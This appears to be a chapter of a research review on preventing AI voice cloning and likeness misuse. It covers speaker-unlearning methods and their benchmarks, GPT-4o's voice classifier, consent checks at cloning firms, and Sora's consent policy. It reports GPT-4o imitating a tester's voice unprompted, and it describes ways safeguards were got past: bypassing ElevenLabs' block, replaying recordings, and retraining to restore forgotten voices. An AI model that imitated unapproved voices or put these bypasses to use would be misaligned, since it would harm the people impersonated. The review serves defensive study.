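Kim, Kim and colleagues measured success with a speaker recogniser that scores how similar the cloned speech is to the recording supplied. To calibrate it, they scored 100 pairs of real recordings by the same person, which averaged 0.66, and 100 pairs by different people, which averaged 0.09.

They then trained VoiceBox from scratch without the recordings of ten speakers. This is removal in Bogen and colleagues' sense, and it barely changed the output. The original model cloned the ten speakers with a similarity of 0.708, and the retrained model scored 0.687. Training the original model further on everyone else's recordings gave 0.675.

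Other work on speaker unlearning can therefore have a different goal. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) deals with speech recognition, where the developer wants to hide whether someone's recordings were in the training data while still transcribing that person's speech as accurately as a stranger's. Achieving the same goal in a cloning model would not stop it from cloning the teacher, because it can clone strangers too.

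### Training on random voices

To make VoiceBox stop copying someone, a developer has to train it to produce something else. This requires recordings of the same words, spoken with the same timing in a different voice, which do not exist for most speakers.

Teacher-guided unlearning, or TGU, gets them from the original model. If VoiceBox receives text without a recording, it produces speech in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. TGU freezes a copy of the original model (the "teacher" of the name) and uses it to generate x̄, a reading of the text in one of these random voices. A second copy receives the same text along with the opted-out speaker's recording, x_f, and learns to produce x̄ anyway:

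L_forget = ‖m ⊙ [u(x̄) − v_new(w, y, x_f)]‖²

For everyone else, training continues with the ordinary VoiceBox loss, L_remain. The total is

L = 0.2 · L_remain + 0.8 · L_forget

The forgetting term has the larger weight, but only about a fifth of the training examples come from opted-out speakers.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation, sample-guided unlearning (SGU). It joins an opted-out speaker's recording to a real recording of someone else, hides the second recording and trains the model to predict it. The model normally fills a gap using the sound on both sides, but here it has sound on only one side, and this seems to damage its ability to clone voices in general.

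| Model | Opted-out speakers, similarity | Other speakers, similarity | Opted-out speakers, word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VoiceBox | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Reversed training | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% |
| Maximum divergence from the original | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% |
| SGU | 0.194 | 0.523 | 2.5% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% |

The word error rate is the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong when it transcribes the generated speech. The third method pushes the model's output for opted-out speakers as far as possible from what it used to be. The output no longer matches those speakers' voices, but the recogniser also gets nearly half the words wrong.

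TGU's 0.169 is about what two recordings of different people might score. The 25 human listeners agreed with the recogniser. On a scale from 1 (not similar at all) to 5 (very similar), they rated the original model's clones of the opted-out speakers 4.44 and TGU's 1.28. They rated TGU's clones of other speakers 4.67, slightly above the original model's 4.47.

These scores were almost the same whether the model forgot one, three or ten speakers. The method also worked on someone who was not in the training data, reducing similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. The schoolteacher is not in the training data either, but she would have to provide much more audio than the three seconds an impersonator needs. In the main test, each of the ten speakers had about 20 minutes of audio, and the unlearning used about 15 minutes of it.

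### Why the voice should be random

A simpler approach would be to replace each opted-out voice with one fixed substitute. Kim, Kim and colleagues object that someone could work backwards from a consistent substitute to the original. If the model always raised the teacher's pitch, for instance, an impersonator could lower it again.

This is a good argument against substitutes that come from the person's own voice. It is much weaker against an unrelated invented voice, since no pitch adjustment would turn that into the teacher's. Randomness can also reveal that a speaker opted out, which the paper doesn't discuss. A user who runs the same recording through the model twice would get two different voices, whereas other people's clones keep the same voice. Nguyen and colleagues criticised GUIDE's replacement faces for revealing the same thing.

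To measure randomness, Kim, Kim and colleagues introduced a score called spk-ZRF (speaker-zero retrain forgetting). For each test sentence, they generate one version with the unlearned model and the speaker's recording, and another with the original model and no recording. The recogniser turns each version into an embedding, and a softmax turns each embedding into a list of shares, P and Q, that add up to one. The score compares the lists using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

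JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

spk-ZRF = 1 − average of JSD(P, Q)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A score near 1 means the unlearned model's voices are close to the random ones.

The score is hard to use because the differences that matter are nearly all within a few hundredths. The original VoiceBox, which copies the ten speakers faithfully, already gets 0.846, and TGU gets 0.871.

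A high score also doesn't prove that the voices vary, because the formula compares each output with one random voice, not with the model's other outputs. An average-sounding voice is usually closer to a random voice than two random voices are to each other, so a model that always produced the same average voice could outscore one that produced random voices. Comparing several outputs from the same recording would test randomness more directly. The paper does plot the embeddings for eight opted-out speakers, and TGU's outputs are mixed together with no cluster for each person, which is better evidence of variety than the score.

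### People who sound alike

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* tests whether unlearning one person harms others who resemble them, which the research on faces had not tested. Kim, Kim and colleagues selected recordings of other speakers that scored above 0.40 for similarity to a recording of a speaker the model had unlearned. That is a strong resemblance, since three-quarters of their pairs of different speakers scored below about 0.17.

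The original model scored 0.637 when cloning these similar speakers, and TGU scored 0.622, a loss no greater than for other speakers. Across all the retained recordings, those closer to a forgotten speaker came out slightly better, with a correlation of 0.14. SGU fell to 0.411 on the similar speakers, so this result depends on the method.

This fits the earlier point that an edit doesn't necessarily do damage just because people resemble each other. But Kim, Kim and colleagues don't report how many people were in the similar group, and their test included no known siblings or impressionists. They also warn that protecting one person could restrict the technology for others who sound like them.

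### TruS and steering during generation

TGU has to retrain the model for each new request. In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) present TruS, which leaves the weights unchanged and adjusts the model's activations as it generates speech. They built it on F5-TTS, an open cloning model that also uses flow matching.

TruS starts from an average speaker. Lee and colleagues run recordings of 30 people, one each, through the model and average their activations at every layer and generation step. Call this average P. When someone submits a recording of an opted-out speaker, its activation X at the same point usually differs from P, and the direction of the difference should mostly reflect that speaker's identity:

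S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

TruS then subtracts the part of the activation that lies along this direction, much as AdaVD does for an erased name:

X_new = X − 1.2 (X · S) S

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average is (3, 0) and the teacher is (3, 1). The direction is then (0, 1), and the result is (3, −0.2). The second number goes slightly below zero because the strength is 1.2 rather than 1. The first number, which she shares with everyone, stays the same because the direction is at right angles to the average. Otherwise, TruS would remove common features too, as AdaVD does.

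Lee and colleagues don't apply this everywhere. For each layer, they calculate the cosine similarity between the speaker's activations and the average speaker's, and average it over all the steps. They steer only the layers where this figure is below

τ = μ + σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across layers. Within those layers, they steer only the steps where the similarity is lower than usual for that layer. Steering every layer hid the training-set speakers slightly better, with a similarity of 0.462 instead of 0.477, but increased the word error rate from 3.25% to 3.71%.

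The method can be applied to people who weren't in the training data because it calculates the direction from the submitted recording. The teacher would not have to provide 15 minutes of speech, and the developer would not have to train anything.

The system still has to recognise that the recording is hers, so TruS keeps a pool of speaker embeddings from everyone who has opted out. Lee and colleagues don't say how close a recording must be to one of these embeddings to count as a match, or how often the check is wrong. In the experiments, they steered the recordings of opted-out speakers and reported the original model's scores for everyone else, which assumes that the matching never fails.

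*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this step can fail. It tested a filter that compared each submitted recording with all the recordings of the opted-out speakers and swapped in someone else's voice if any pair scored above 0.86, the recogniser's default cut-off. With only one person on the list, the similarity between other speakers and their clones dropped from 0.87 to 0.63, the same score as for the person who had opted out. The filter had apparently replaced almost everybody's voice. Checking against every recording gives each innocent speaker many chances of a false match, so a better design would probably replace fewer of them. But TruS depends on this kind of check to keep the service usable for people who sound like the teacher.

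### Results side by side

Lee and colleagues also used the original code to adapt TGU and SGU to F5-TTS, which provides an outside test of both methods. Each row covers ten opted-out speakers, and the arrows point from the original model's results to the modified model's.

| Method and model | Opted-out similarity | Other speakers' similarity | Opted-out word error rate | Reported training time |
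|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGU, VoiceBox | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 | 2.1% → 2.4% | Not given (145,000 updates) |
| TGU, F5-TTS | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 | 3.36% → 4.03% | 430 hours |
| SGU, F5-TTS | 0.657 → 0.106 | 0.678 → 0.290 | 3.36% → 3.70% | 48 hours |
| TruS, speakers in training data | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged if matching is perfect | 3.36% → 3.25% | None |
| TruS, speakers not in training data | 0.668 → 0.488 | Unchanged if matching is perfect | 2.03% → 3.26% | None |

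The times are for two A6000 graphics cards. TGU did far worse on F5-TTS than on VoiceBox, both at hiding opted-out speakers and at preserving the model's ability to clone others. SGU hid opted-out speakers thoroughly but ruined the model's cloning of everyone else.

TruS is the most practical of these methods, but it may not hide people well enough. In the calibration by Kim, Kim and colleagues, three-quarters of same-speaker pairs scored above 0.57 and three-quarters of different-speaker pairs scored below 0.17. TruS's score of 0.48 is much closer to the same-speaker scores. Lee and colleagues used a different recogniser, so the scales may not match exactly, and they ran no listening test that could show whether the teacher's pupils would still recognise her.

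TruS says that earlier methods can't handle people outside the training data, but TGU had passed such a test with one speaker. TruS adds a way to handle such people without retraining.

Another test checked whether TruS preserves emotion. On recordings by actors, the emotional similarity between the recording and the clone was 0.732 without TruS and 0.723 with it. But F5-TTS barely cloned these actors' voices even without TruS, so there was little identity to remove. Speaker similarity was 0.217 without TruS and 0.131 with it.

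### Long lists of speakers

Lertpetchpun and colleagues ran a second outside test of the teacher-guided approach, using the StyleTTS2 model and up to 100 speakers. Their version uses other people's voices from the training set as targets, which raises the same ethical question as PIU's use of real people as anchors. They also tried taking the target directly from the model's encoding of a real recording, and adding a loss that pushes the output away from opted-out speakers.

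Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen clone of a retained speaker is closer to its source recording than a randomly chosen clone of an opted-out speaker is to its own. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means none.

| Method | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original StyleTTS2 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Teacher-guided | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
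| Target from a real recording | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| The same, with the extra loss | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Filter with perfect matching | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

With 100 speakers, the teacher-guided version hardly distinguishes those who opted out from those who didn't. The extra loss helps, but for a single speaker it raised the word error rate from 3.0% to 7.9% and made the speech sound clearly less natural, according to an automatic rating. On long lists of opted-out speakers, a filter would beat all the retraining methods if it always recognised the speaker, which no real filter does.

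These scores are for speakers in StyleTTS2's training data. The teacher-guided method suppressed one speaker from outside that data more easily, scoring 0.90, though one person is weak evidence. Lertpetchpun and colleagues argue that a model represents people more strongly if it was trained on them, and the best method for each list length scored slightly higher on speakers who weren't in the training data.

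They also worry that a replacement voice could resemble somebody else on the opt-out list. In nearly all of these tests, the average score between an output and its closest match among the other opted-out speakers was at least 0.91, above the recogniser's 0.86 cut-off. But the perfect filter, which clones a retained speaker instead, scored the same or nearly the same. The high scores may therefore reflect how readily this recogniser finds a match among many speakers more than they reflect leaks from the unlearned models.

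### Requests that arrive one at a time

A real service would receive opt-out requests over months or years. In *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that TGU fails badly in this situation. They made VoiceBox forget one speaker, deleted that person's recordings, and used the resulting model to process the next request. Three of the four authors also worked on TGU.

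| Method | First speaker, after request 1 | After request 2 | After request 3 | Other speakers, after request 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGU | 0.164 | 0.612 | 0.603 | 0.582 |
| SGU | 0.165 | 0.178 | 0.233 | 0.315 |
| CORTIS | 0.162 | 0.185 | 0.172 | 0.557 |

The original model scored 0.721 for the first speaker and 0.649 for other speakers. With TGU, the second request therefore brought back most of the first speaker's voice, although the training used none of their recordings. The likely cause is the part of the loss that preserves other people's voices, which trains the model to copy whoever is in the recording. After the first request, the loss no longer makes an exception for the first speaker.

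The developer could keep everyone's recordings and redo the whole list whenever a new request arrives, but then a person who asks a company to forget their voice has to let it store their recordings indefinitely. Each redo also takes longer as the list grows. On two A100 chips, TGU took 29 hours for one request and 87.5 hours to redo three.

Kim, Kang and colleagues propose a method called CORTIS to avoid this. For each request, it scores every weight by how much it matters for forgetting the new speaker, divided by how much it matters for retained speakers or for any earlier request, whichever is greater. Only the top 30% of weights can change. The method then removes from each update δ any movement along the directions that earlier requests used:

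δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

The columns of U are those earlier directions. SPEED protects names similarly, by blocking changes in certain directions. Both parts of CORTIS matter. When Kim, Kang and colleagues limited which weights could change but skipped the second step, the first two speakers' scores rose to 0.334 and 0.397 after the third request.

After five requests, all five speakers had similarity scores below 0.18, and the third request had taken only 3.5 hours. But similarity for other speakers fell to 0.527, nearly a fifth below the original model. The paper treats anything under 0.46 as a failure, and a service with hundreds of requests could fall below that. The five speakers also had very different voices, which probably made them easier to keep apart.

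CORTIS deletes the recordings but keeps the measurements of important weights and past directions that it computed from them. Kim, Kang and colleagues rule out a rival method partly because it stores a separate model for each forgotten speaker, derived from that person's data. A similar objection could apply to the measurements that CORTIS keeps.

### Which attacks researchers have tried

*Do Not Mimic My Voice* reports the only deliberate attempt to recover forgotten voices, which requires the model's weights. Kim, Kim and colleagues retrained the TGU model on its ten forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per person, similarity to those speakers rose to 0.735, higher than before the unlearning, while similarity for other speakers fell to 0.303. With one minute per person, similarity to the forgotten speakers stayed at 0.162, and the model became even worse at cloning others.

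The TGU paper concludes that an attacker can't restore the original model. This is true of the model's general cloning ability, but the teacher cares about her own voice, and 15 minutes of audio brought the unlearned voice back completely. The paper also points out that anyone with that much audio could train another speech model on it instead. That is a fair defence of TGU, but it also limits what unlearning can achieve.

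The result for one minute is more encouraging, but it is undermined by the CORTIS experiments, in which a forgotten voice returned when the model was trained only on other people's speech. Suriyakumar and colleagues found the same with celebrities' faces. An attacker who has the weights may therefore need less of the teacher's speech than the recovery test suggests.

Kim, Kim and colleagues also varied how strongly the recording and text guide the output, a setting that anyone running the model can change. When they turned off the extra guidance, similarity for forgotten speakers rose from 0.169 to 0.265. That is still low, but the protection depends partly on settings outside the weights.

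None of these papers reports whether unlearning holds when someone alters an opted-out speaker's recording, for example by adding noise, shifting the pitch or changing the speed. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* includes a noise experiment, but it tests whether unlearning harms the model's ability to clean up damaged recordings of other people. Similarity was 0.641 with TGU and 0.666 with the original model. Ordinary differences between recordings also need more testing. VoiceBox's forgotten speakers came from a collection of audiobooks, and the model might respond quite differently to a voicemail from the same person.

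Altered recordings are a particular concern for TruS because they could fail to match the pool of opted-out speakers and still carry enough of the voice to clone. Lee and colleagues report no adversarial tests. A company could add a check on the finished speech, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But users who run F5-TTS themselves can leave out TruS, as they can leave out GRACE's adapters.

All of these cloning tests used speech, so singing also remains an open question. The nearest work on music, *No Encore* (2026), applies existing unlearning methods to a text-to-music model to prevent the use of copyrighted works from the training data. Keeping a singer's voice out of other people's songs would need a different test, starting with whether a model trained to forget their speaking voice can still copy their singing.

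## How OpenAI limited GPT-4o to approved voices

Speaker unlearning starts from a block-list of people whose voices a model should not copy. In 2024, OpenAI instead used an allow-list for GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. It approved a few voices and tried to stop all the others.

GPT-4o needed this limit because it could imitate the user's voice. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), ChatGPT's original voice feature chained three models together: one transcribed the user's speech, one wrote a reply and one read the reply aloud. The last model received only text, so it couldn't imitate the user's voice. GPT-4o does everything in a single network, and the user's voice is part of the input it continues from, much like the recording a user gives to VoiceBox.

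OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a report on the model's risks and safeguards, describes rare cases in testing where GPT-4o began to imitate the user's voice without being asked. In one example, described in The Decoder's *GPT-4o's unexpected party trick*, the model shouted "No!" and then continued in a voice like the tester's. OpenAI was also concerned about deliberate impersonation, in which someone uploads a clip of another person and asks for a speech in that voice.

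### The two layers

The first layer is training. The system message, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, includes a sample of the preset voice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on example replies in that voice so that it would take its voice from the system message rather than from any speech later in the conversation. The model can still copy a voice from a sample, and apparently does so to produce the preset voice. The training influences whose sample it copies.

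The second layer is a separate classifier that checks the speech while GPT-4o is producing it. If the voice doesn't match the selected preset, the system blocks the output and ends the conversation, even if the voice is another approved one.

OpenAI gives these results for the classifier:

| Language | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Recall is the share of deviations the classifier caught. Precision is the share of its alarms that were correct, so four or five alarms in every hundred were false.

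The test included other preset voices, various human recordings and clips in which GPT-4o had copied a voice from the prompt. OpenAI says that the classifier caught every "meaningful" deviation, but doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of examples. The number matters because even if the classifier caught 300 out of 300, its true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. Many of the examples may also have been easy to catch, since most human voices sound quite unlike any given preset.

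### Why it is easier to check for one voice

The classifier has to compare each reply with only one voice, so it avoids the false matches that build up as a block-list grows. Suppose a recogniser wrongly matches two different speakers 0.1% of the time. With 1,000 people on a block-list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the share of innocent replies it would stop is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

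An allow-list needs only one comparison, even if a million people object. OpenAI can also record as much clean audio of its own presets as it likes, while an objector might have only an old voicemail to offer. The schoolteacher doesn't have to send OpenAI a recording, or even know that the product exists, because the system should block any voice that doesn't match the preset.

The drawback is that nobody can choose a voice outside the approved list. That is acceptable for an assistant, since most people who talk to ChatGPT don't need it to sound like anyone in particular. A voice-cloning company can't adopt the same limit, because its product is the ability to copy new voices.

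### False alarms when drift is rare

A precision of 0.96 sounds as if nearly every interrupted conversation had gone wrong. In ordinary use, the opposite is more likely, because almost all replies are in the right voice. Precision depends on three numbers:

precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of replies that drift into another voice, r is recall and f is the share of normal replies that the classifier wrongly flags. OpenAI doesn't publish π or f, so the following figures are invented. Suppose one reply in 100,000 drifts, and the classifier catches every case but also flags 0.1% of normal replies. Out of ten million replies, it would correctly stop 100 and wrongly stop about 10,000, which is a precision of about 1%.

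If the same classifier were tested on a set in which half the replies had drifted, its precision would be 99.9%. That figure would be higher only because the test set contains far more drift than real conversations do, which leaves fewer normal replies to set off false alarms.

For the same reason, the published 0.96 is weak evidence of how often the classifier interrupts people. If half of OpenAI's test examples were deviations, the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of the normal ones, but if only a tenth were, it flagged about 0.5%. The rate in real use could also differ, since the normal examples may have been harder or easier to classify than everyday speech.

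False alarms are more noticeable in long conversations. At a rate of 0.1% per reply, a conversation with 20 replies has about a 2% chance of being cut off by mistake. OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier disconnects more conversations than necessary in languages other than English, although its precision in those languages is only 0.01 lower. Still, a hundred mistaken interruptions may be acceptable to prevent one imitation if users only have to start again.

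GPT-Live, which replaced GPT-4o's voice mode as ChatGPT's default in July 2026, still uses preset voices in ChatGPT, and there are now nine. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) gives no precision or recall for a voice check. It warns that its tests for harmful content are "not prevalence weighted", so the results don't reflect rates in ordinary use. The same warning would have been useful beside the GPT-4o figures. OpenAI also had testers try the new models without any outside safeguards, and found that the models followed its policy on voice cloning and impersonation. This suggests that training now contributes more to preventing imitation, though OpenAI gives no numbers.

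### When an approved voice sounds like someone else

The classifier can confirm that GPT-4o is using an approved voice, but it can't detect whether that voice resembles someone who never agreed to it. In May 2024, the actress Scarlett Johansson said that Sky, one of ChatGPT's preset voices, sounded strikingly like her, and that she had turned down a request from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to voice ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that another actress had recorded Sky in her own natural voice, but it stopped offering the voice.

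Both accounts of the voice could be true, because an actress can consent to the use of her voice and listeners can still mistake it for someone else's. If OpenAI's account is right, withdrawing Sky protected Johansson to the detriment of an actress who had only used her natural speaking voice.

David Greene, a former host of *Morning Edition* on the US public radio network NPR, sued Google in January 2026 over NotebookLM, a product that turns documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. His complaint, Boies Schiller Flexner's *Greene v. Google* (2026), alleges that Google trained the product on his voice and deliberately made the male host sound like him. Google denies this, and a spokesperson told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the voice is based on "a paid professional actor".

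Greene's evidence includes an analysis by a voice-recognition company, which gave a confidence rating of 53% to 60% that Google had used his voice in training. The scale runs from −100% to 100%, and the company treats anything above 50% as relatively strong evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It found little or no similarity between the artificial host and other NPR hosts, so the match is less likely to reflect only a public-radio style.

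That is some evidence of resemblance but weak evidence about training, because an actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce the same score. It would help to run the comparison with the actor Google says it hired, and with a large group of unrelated men to see how often a stranger scores above 50%. The evidence from listeners is mixed. The complaint quotes a writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, who thought the host sounded "eerily like" Greene, but it also cites a travel-technology site whose quoted review compares the podcast only to a typical NPR explainer. A blind test with people who know Greene's voice would be more informative than either.

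Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copying recordings and so fell under copyright law. Judge Charles Breyer disagreed and sent it back to state court in July. In his *Order Granting Motion to Remand* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he held that Greene's claims concern the product's output, not its training data, and that copyright doesn't cover a voice. He relied on a 1988 ruling in favour of the singer Bette Midler, after an advertiser hired a sound-alike to imitate her voice. Google objected that Midler's case involved a human mimic, but Breyer found that the ruling covered imitation in general.

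The order decided only which court should hear the case. Coats (2026) reported in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* that a California judge overruled Google's demurrer in October. A demurrer argues that the claims would fail even if the alleged facts were true. Google now has to answer the claims, but no court has found that the voice is Greene's or that Google imitated him.

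A classifier like GPT-4o's wouldn't have prevented this dispute, because it would have approved the voice Greene objects to and stopped only podcasts in which the host drifted from that voice.

A company could instead compare each candidate voice with recordings of well-known people before release. This again requires a long list of people, but the company has to search it only once per voice. Checking nine voices against 10,000 public figures takes 90,000 comparisons. At a false match rate of 0.1%, that would produce about 90 false matches, few enough for staff to listen to them all. The check wouldn't protect private people, and someone would still have to decide how much resemblance is too much.

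### OpenAI's rules for custom voices

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can now create voices beyond the presets, and OpenAI's documentation describes two ways to do it. The first, open only to eligible customers, is to copy a voice from a recorded sample. The speaker must also record a set sentence of consent, and the system rejects the request if the voice in the consent recording doesn't match the sample. This keeps the main advantage of the allow-list, because the system compares two recordings instead of checking a voice against everyone who might object.

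The second way is to describe a voice in words, including its accent, pitch, texture and pace. Any customer of OpenAI's API can do this without a consent recording, and each organisation can create up to 100 voices. The rules forbid asking for an imitation of a named person. But a description can produce a likeness without naming anyone, as Yang and colleagues found with faces, and this can happen by accident. OpenAI warns that the voices "aren't guaranteed to be unique", and its documentation mentions no check of finished voices against those of real people.

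The list of permitted voices therefore includes described voices that no actor recorded and that OpenAI may never have listened to. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried a watermark, which can help show that a recording is artificial but doesn't make the voice less like Greene's or Johansson's.

### ElevenLabs' blocked voices and consent checks

ElevenLabs sells voice cloning to the public, so it can't limit customers to a few presets and instead blocks certain famous voices. Its policy page, *What are No-Go Voices?*, originally covered political figures, including those involved in US and UK elections, and now covers "prominent public figures" more generally. ElevenLabs' *An update on our preparation for elections* puts the number of blocked voices in the hundreds, including those of celebrities.

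ElevenLabs' policy followed a robocall that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice, made with the company's tools. When the policy was new, 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that its journalists could still clone the voices of Biden and Taylor Swift. They needed only an ordinary account, which cost $1 a month at first, and didn't need access to the model's weights. The early block could therefore fail for the people it was meant to protect, but the test doesn't show how often it failed and may not apply to the current system.

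Most people aren't famous enough for such a list, so their protection depends on whether the service checks for consent. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (March 2025) covered a test of six cloning services by Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products. The testers used existing audio of one of its employees. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to clone the voice. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning.

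The other two companies required more. Resemble AI required live audio, but the testers easily got past this with a recording. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which NBC Miami described as hard to fake without another cloning service. Someone could presumably use another service to fake OpenAI's consent sentence too, so a careful company's check can fail if other companies' checks are weaker.

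ElevenLabs' *Safety* page now says that customers must pass "technological verification" to use its Professional Voice Cloning tool. It doesn't explain how this works or mention the same requirement for the company's other cloning tools. The company acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but gives no rates for either. Verification can protect the schoolteacher only if the impersonator chooses a tool that requires it.

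## How Sora blocked public figures and handled consent

OpenAI's Sora app turned written prompts into short videos with sound. OpenAI tried to allow real people in these videos only if they had agreed to appear. This rule is harder to enforce than GPT-4o's limit on voices. GPT-4o's classifier can stop any voice that doesn't match the chosen preset, but a video generator has to be able to invent people, so it can't stop every face that isn't on a list. OpenAI had to distinguish invented people from real people who hadn't consented.

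### The first three weeks

OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025. *Launching Sora responsibly* (OpenAI, 2025), the safety statement for the launch, describes the consent system. Users could create a "cameo" that captured their appearance and voice, choose who else could use it in videos, and withdraw that permission at any time. They could also see and delete any video that included their cameo, even other people's drafts. The app was supposed to block depictions of public figures who hadn't made a cameo. According to iAfrica, OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters" after losing a legal challenge from a company called Cameo.

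Some celebrities agreed to appear in Sora videos. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul gave his permission, and *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) describes videos of him causing a scene on a plane and talking to police about a fake hit-and-run.

The actor Bryan Cranston had not opted in to Sora 2, but early users were still able to generate his face and voice. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the US actors' union. In the second week of October, two large talent agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, opted their clients out of Sora 2. Living actors would have had little need to opt out if the app had reliably blocked the likenesses of everyone who hadn't opted in.

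Sora gave dead public figures less protection than living people. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a block on all real people except users who consented, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reports that OpenAI at first allowed videos of dead celebrities. MPR News (2025) reported that users made videos of the children's television host Fred Rogers, the rapper Tupac Shakur and the comedian Robin Williams. Users also made many videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and his daughter Bernice King asked people to stop sending them to her.

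On 16 October, OpenAI blocked new videos of King at his estate's request, as Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Is Prohibiting Sora Users From Generating Videos of Martin Luther King* reports. In a joint statement with the estate, OpenAI said there were free speech interests in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should have the final say. Representatives of a dead person could now ask OpenAI to block that person's likeness. IBTimes UK quotes a version of this policy that refers to people who died recently, which is hard to interpret because King had been dead for 57 years.

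Sora therefore required consent to depict living people but allowed depictions of dead people by default, so families had to find the videos and ask OpenAI to stop them. SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, had already objected to a similar burden on the owners of films and characters, saying that they couldn't feasibly find every use of their material.

Cranston, OpenAI, SAG-AFTRA and the agencies issued a joint statement on 20 October. OpenAI expressed regret in it for the videos, which it called unintentional, and said its policy had required opt-in from the start (republished by Geek Therapy as *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*, 2025). It agreed to work with the union and the agencies on stronger safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*.

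The system therefore did not fully enforce the rule. The phrase "some outputs" in the statement could mean a handful of videos or thousands. They may have got through because users asked for a character Cranston had played, and a filter that looks for his name would miss the character's name.

### Uploaded photographs and the end of Sora

At launch, the rule on uploads mattered most for the schoolteacher. OpenAI restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person and banned all video uploads. This guarded the most likely route to her likeness and needed no list of people, because the system only has to detect that a photograph shows a person, without identifying them.

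By March 2026, OpenAI had relaxed this rule so that people could make videos of family and friends. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), users could upload photographs of people after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI restricted the content of these videos more than that of videos with characters, and restricted it further if the photograph showed a child. But it relied on the uploader's word for whether the people pictured had consented, much as several voice-cloning companies do.

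OpenAI published these rules on 23 March and announced the next day that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision mainly to the computing power the app used. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the closing date for the API, which let other companies use the model. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said it wouldn't offer video generation in ChatGPT.

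OpenAI says it will permanently delete users' Sora data as part of the closure, after any final export period. For people who made a character, that should include their recorded faces and voices.

### The checks on each video

OpenAI checked a request at several points, and each check could catch something the others missed.

Classifiers checked the text prompt and any images that came with it. In the first version of Sora, OpenAI kept block-lists of forbidden words and phrases, and a language model rewrote prompts to remove the names of public figures. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), this rewriting also made the model less likely to produce a private person's likeness from their name. A separate filter screened for prompts that might misuse someone's likeness. OpenAI built Sora 2's protections on this earlier system.

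After Sora 2 had made a video, automated systems examined its frames and a written description of the scene. A model that OpenAI had trained to reason about the company's policies could then block the video. At least in the first version of Sora, these checks used only a sample of the frames, taking one per second to look for deceptive election videos and two per second to look for sexual content involving children.

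Sora 2 transcribed the speech in each video and checked the transcript. This can catch a forbidden statement, but a transcript doesn't show whose voice was used. If Sora 2 imitated Cranston reading a weather forecast, the transcript would look harmless. OpenAI says it had guards to ensure that people consented to the use of their voices, but it describes no check that compared the sound of a finished video with a real person's voice. GPT-4o's classifier makes this kind of comparison between the model's output and its preset voices.

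After a video was published, the owner of a character in it could delete or report it, and OpenAI scanned everything in the public feed. Watermarks and hidden data marked the videos as artificial. Withdrawing permission could stop people from making new videos with a character, but it couldn't remove copies they had already downloaded.

OpenAI's documentation is fairly detailed about where these checks took place but much vaguer about how well they recognised people. The safety pages refer to "measures to block depictions of public figures" without explaining how the system decided who was a public figure, whether it compared faces with photographs, or how often it failed. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes that OpenAI's March 2026 page explains the product's safety features and doesn't independently assess whether they work.

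### Real people in ChatGPT's images

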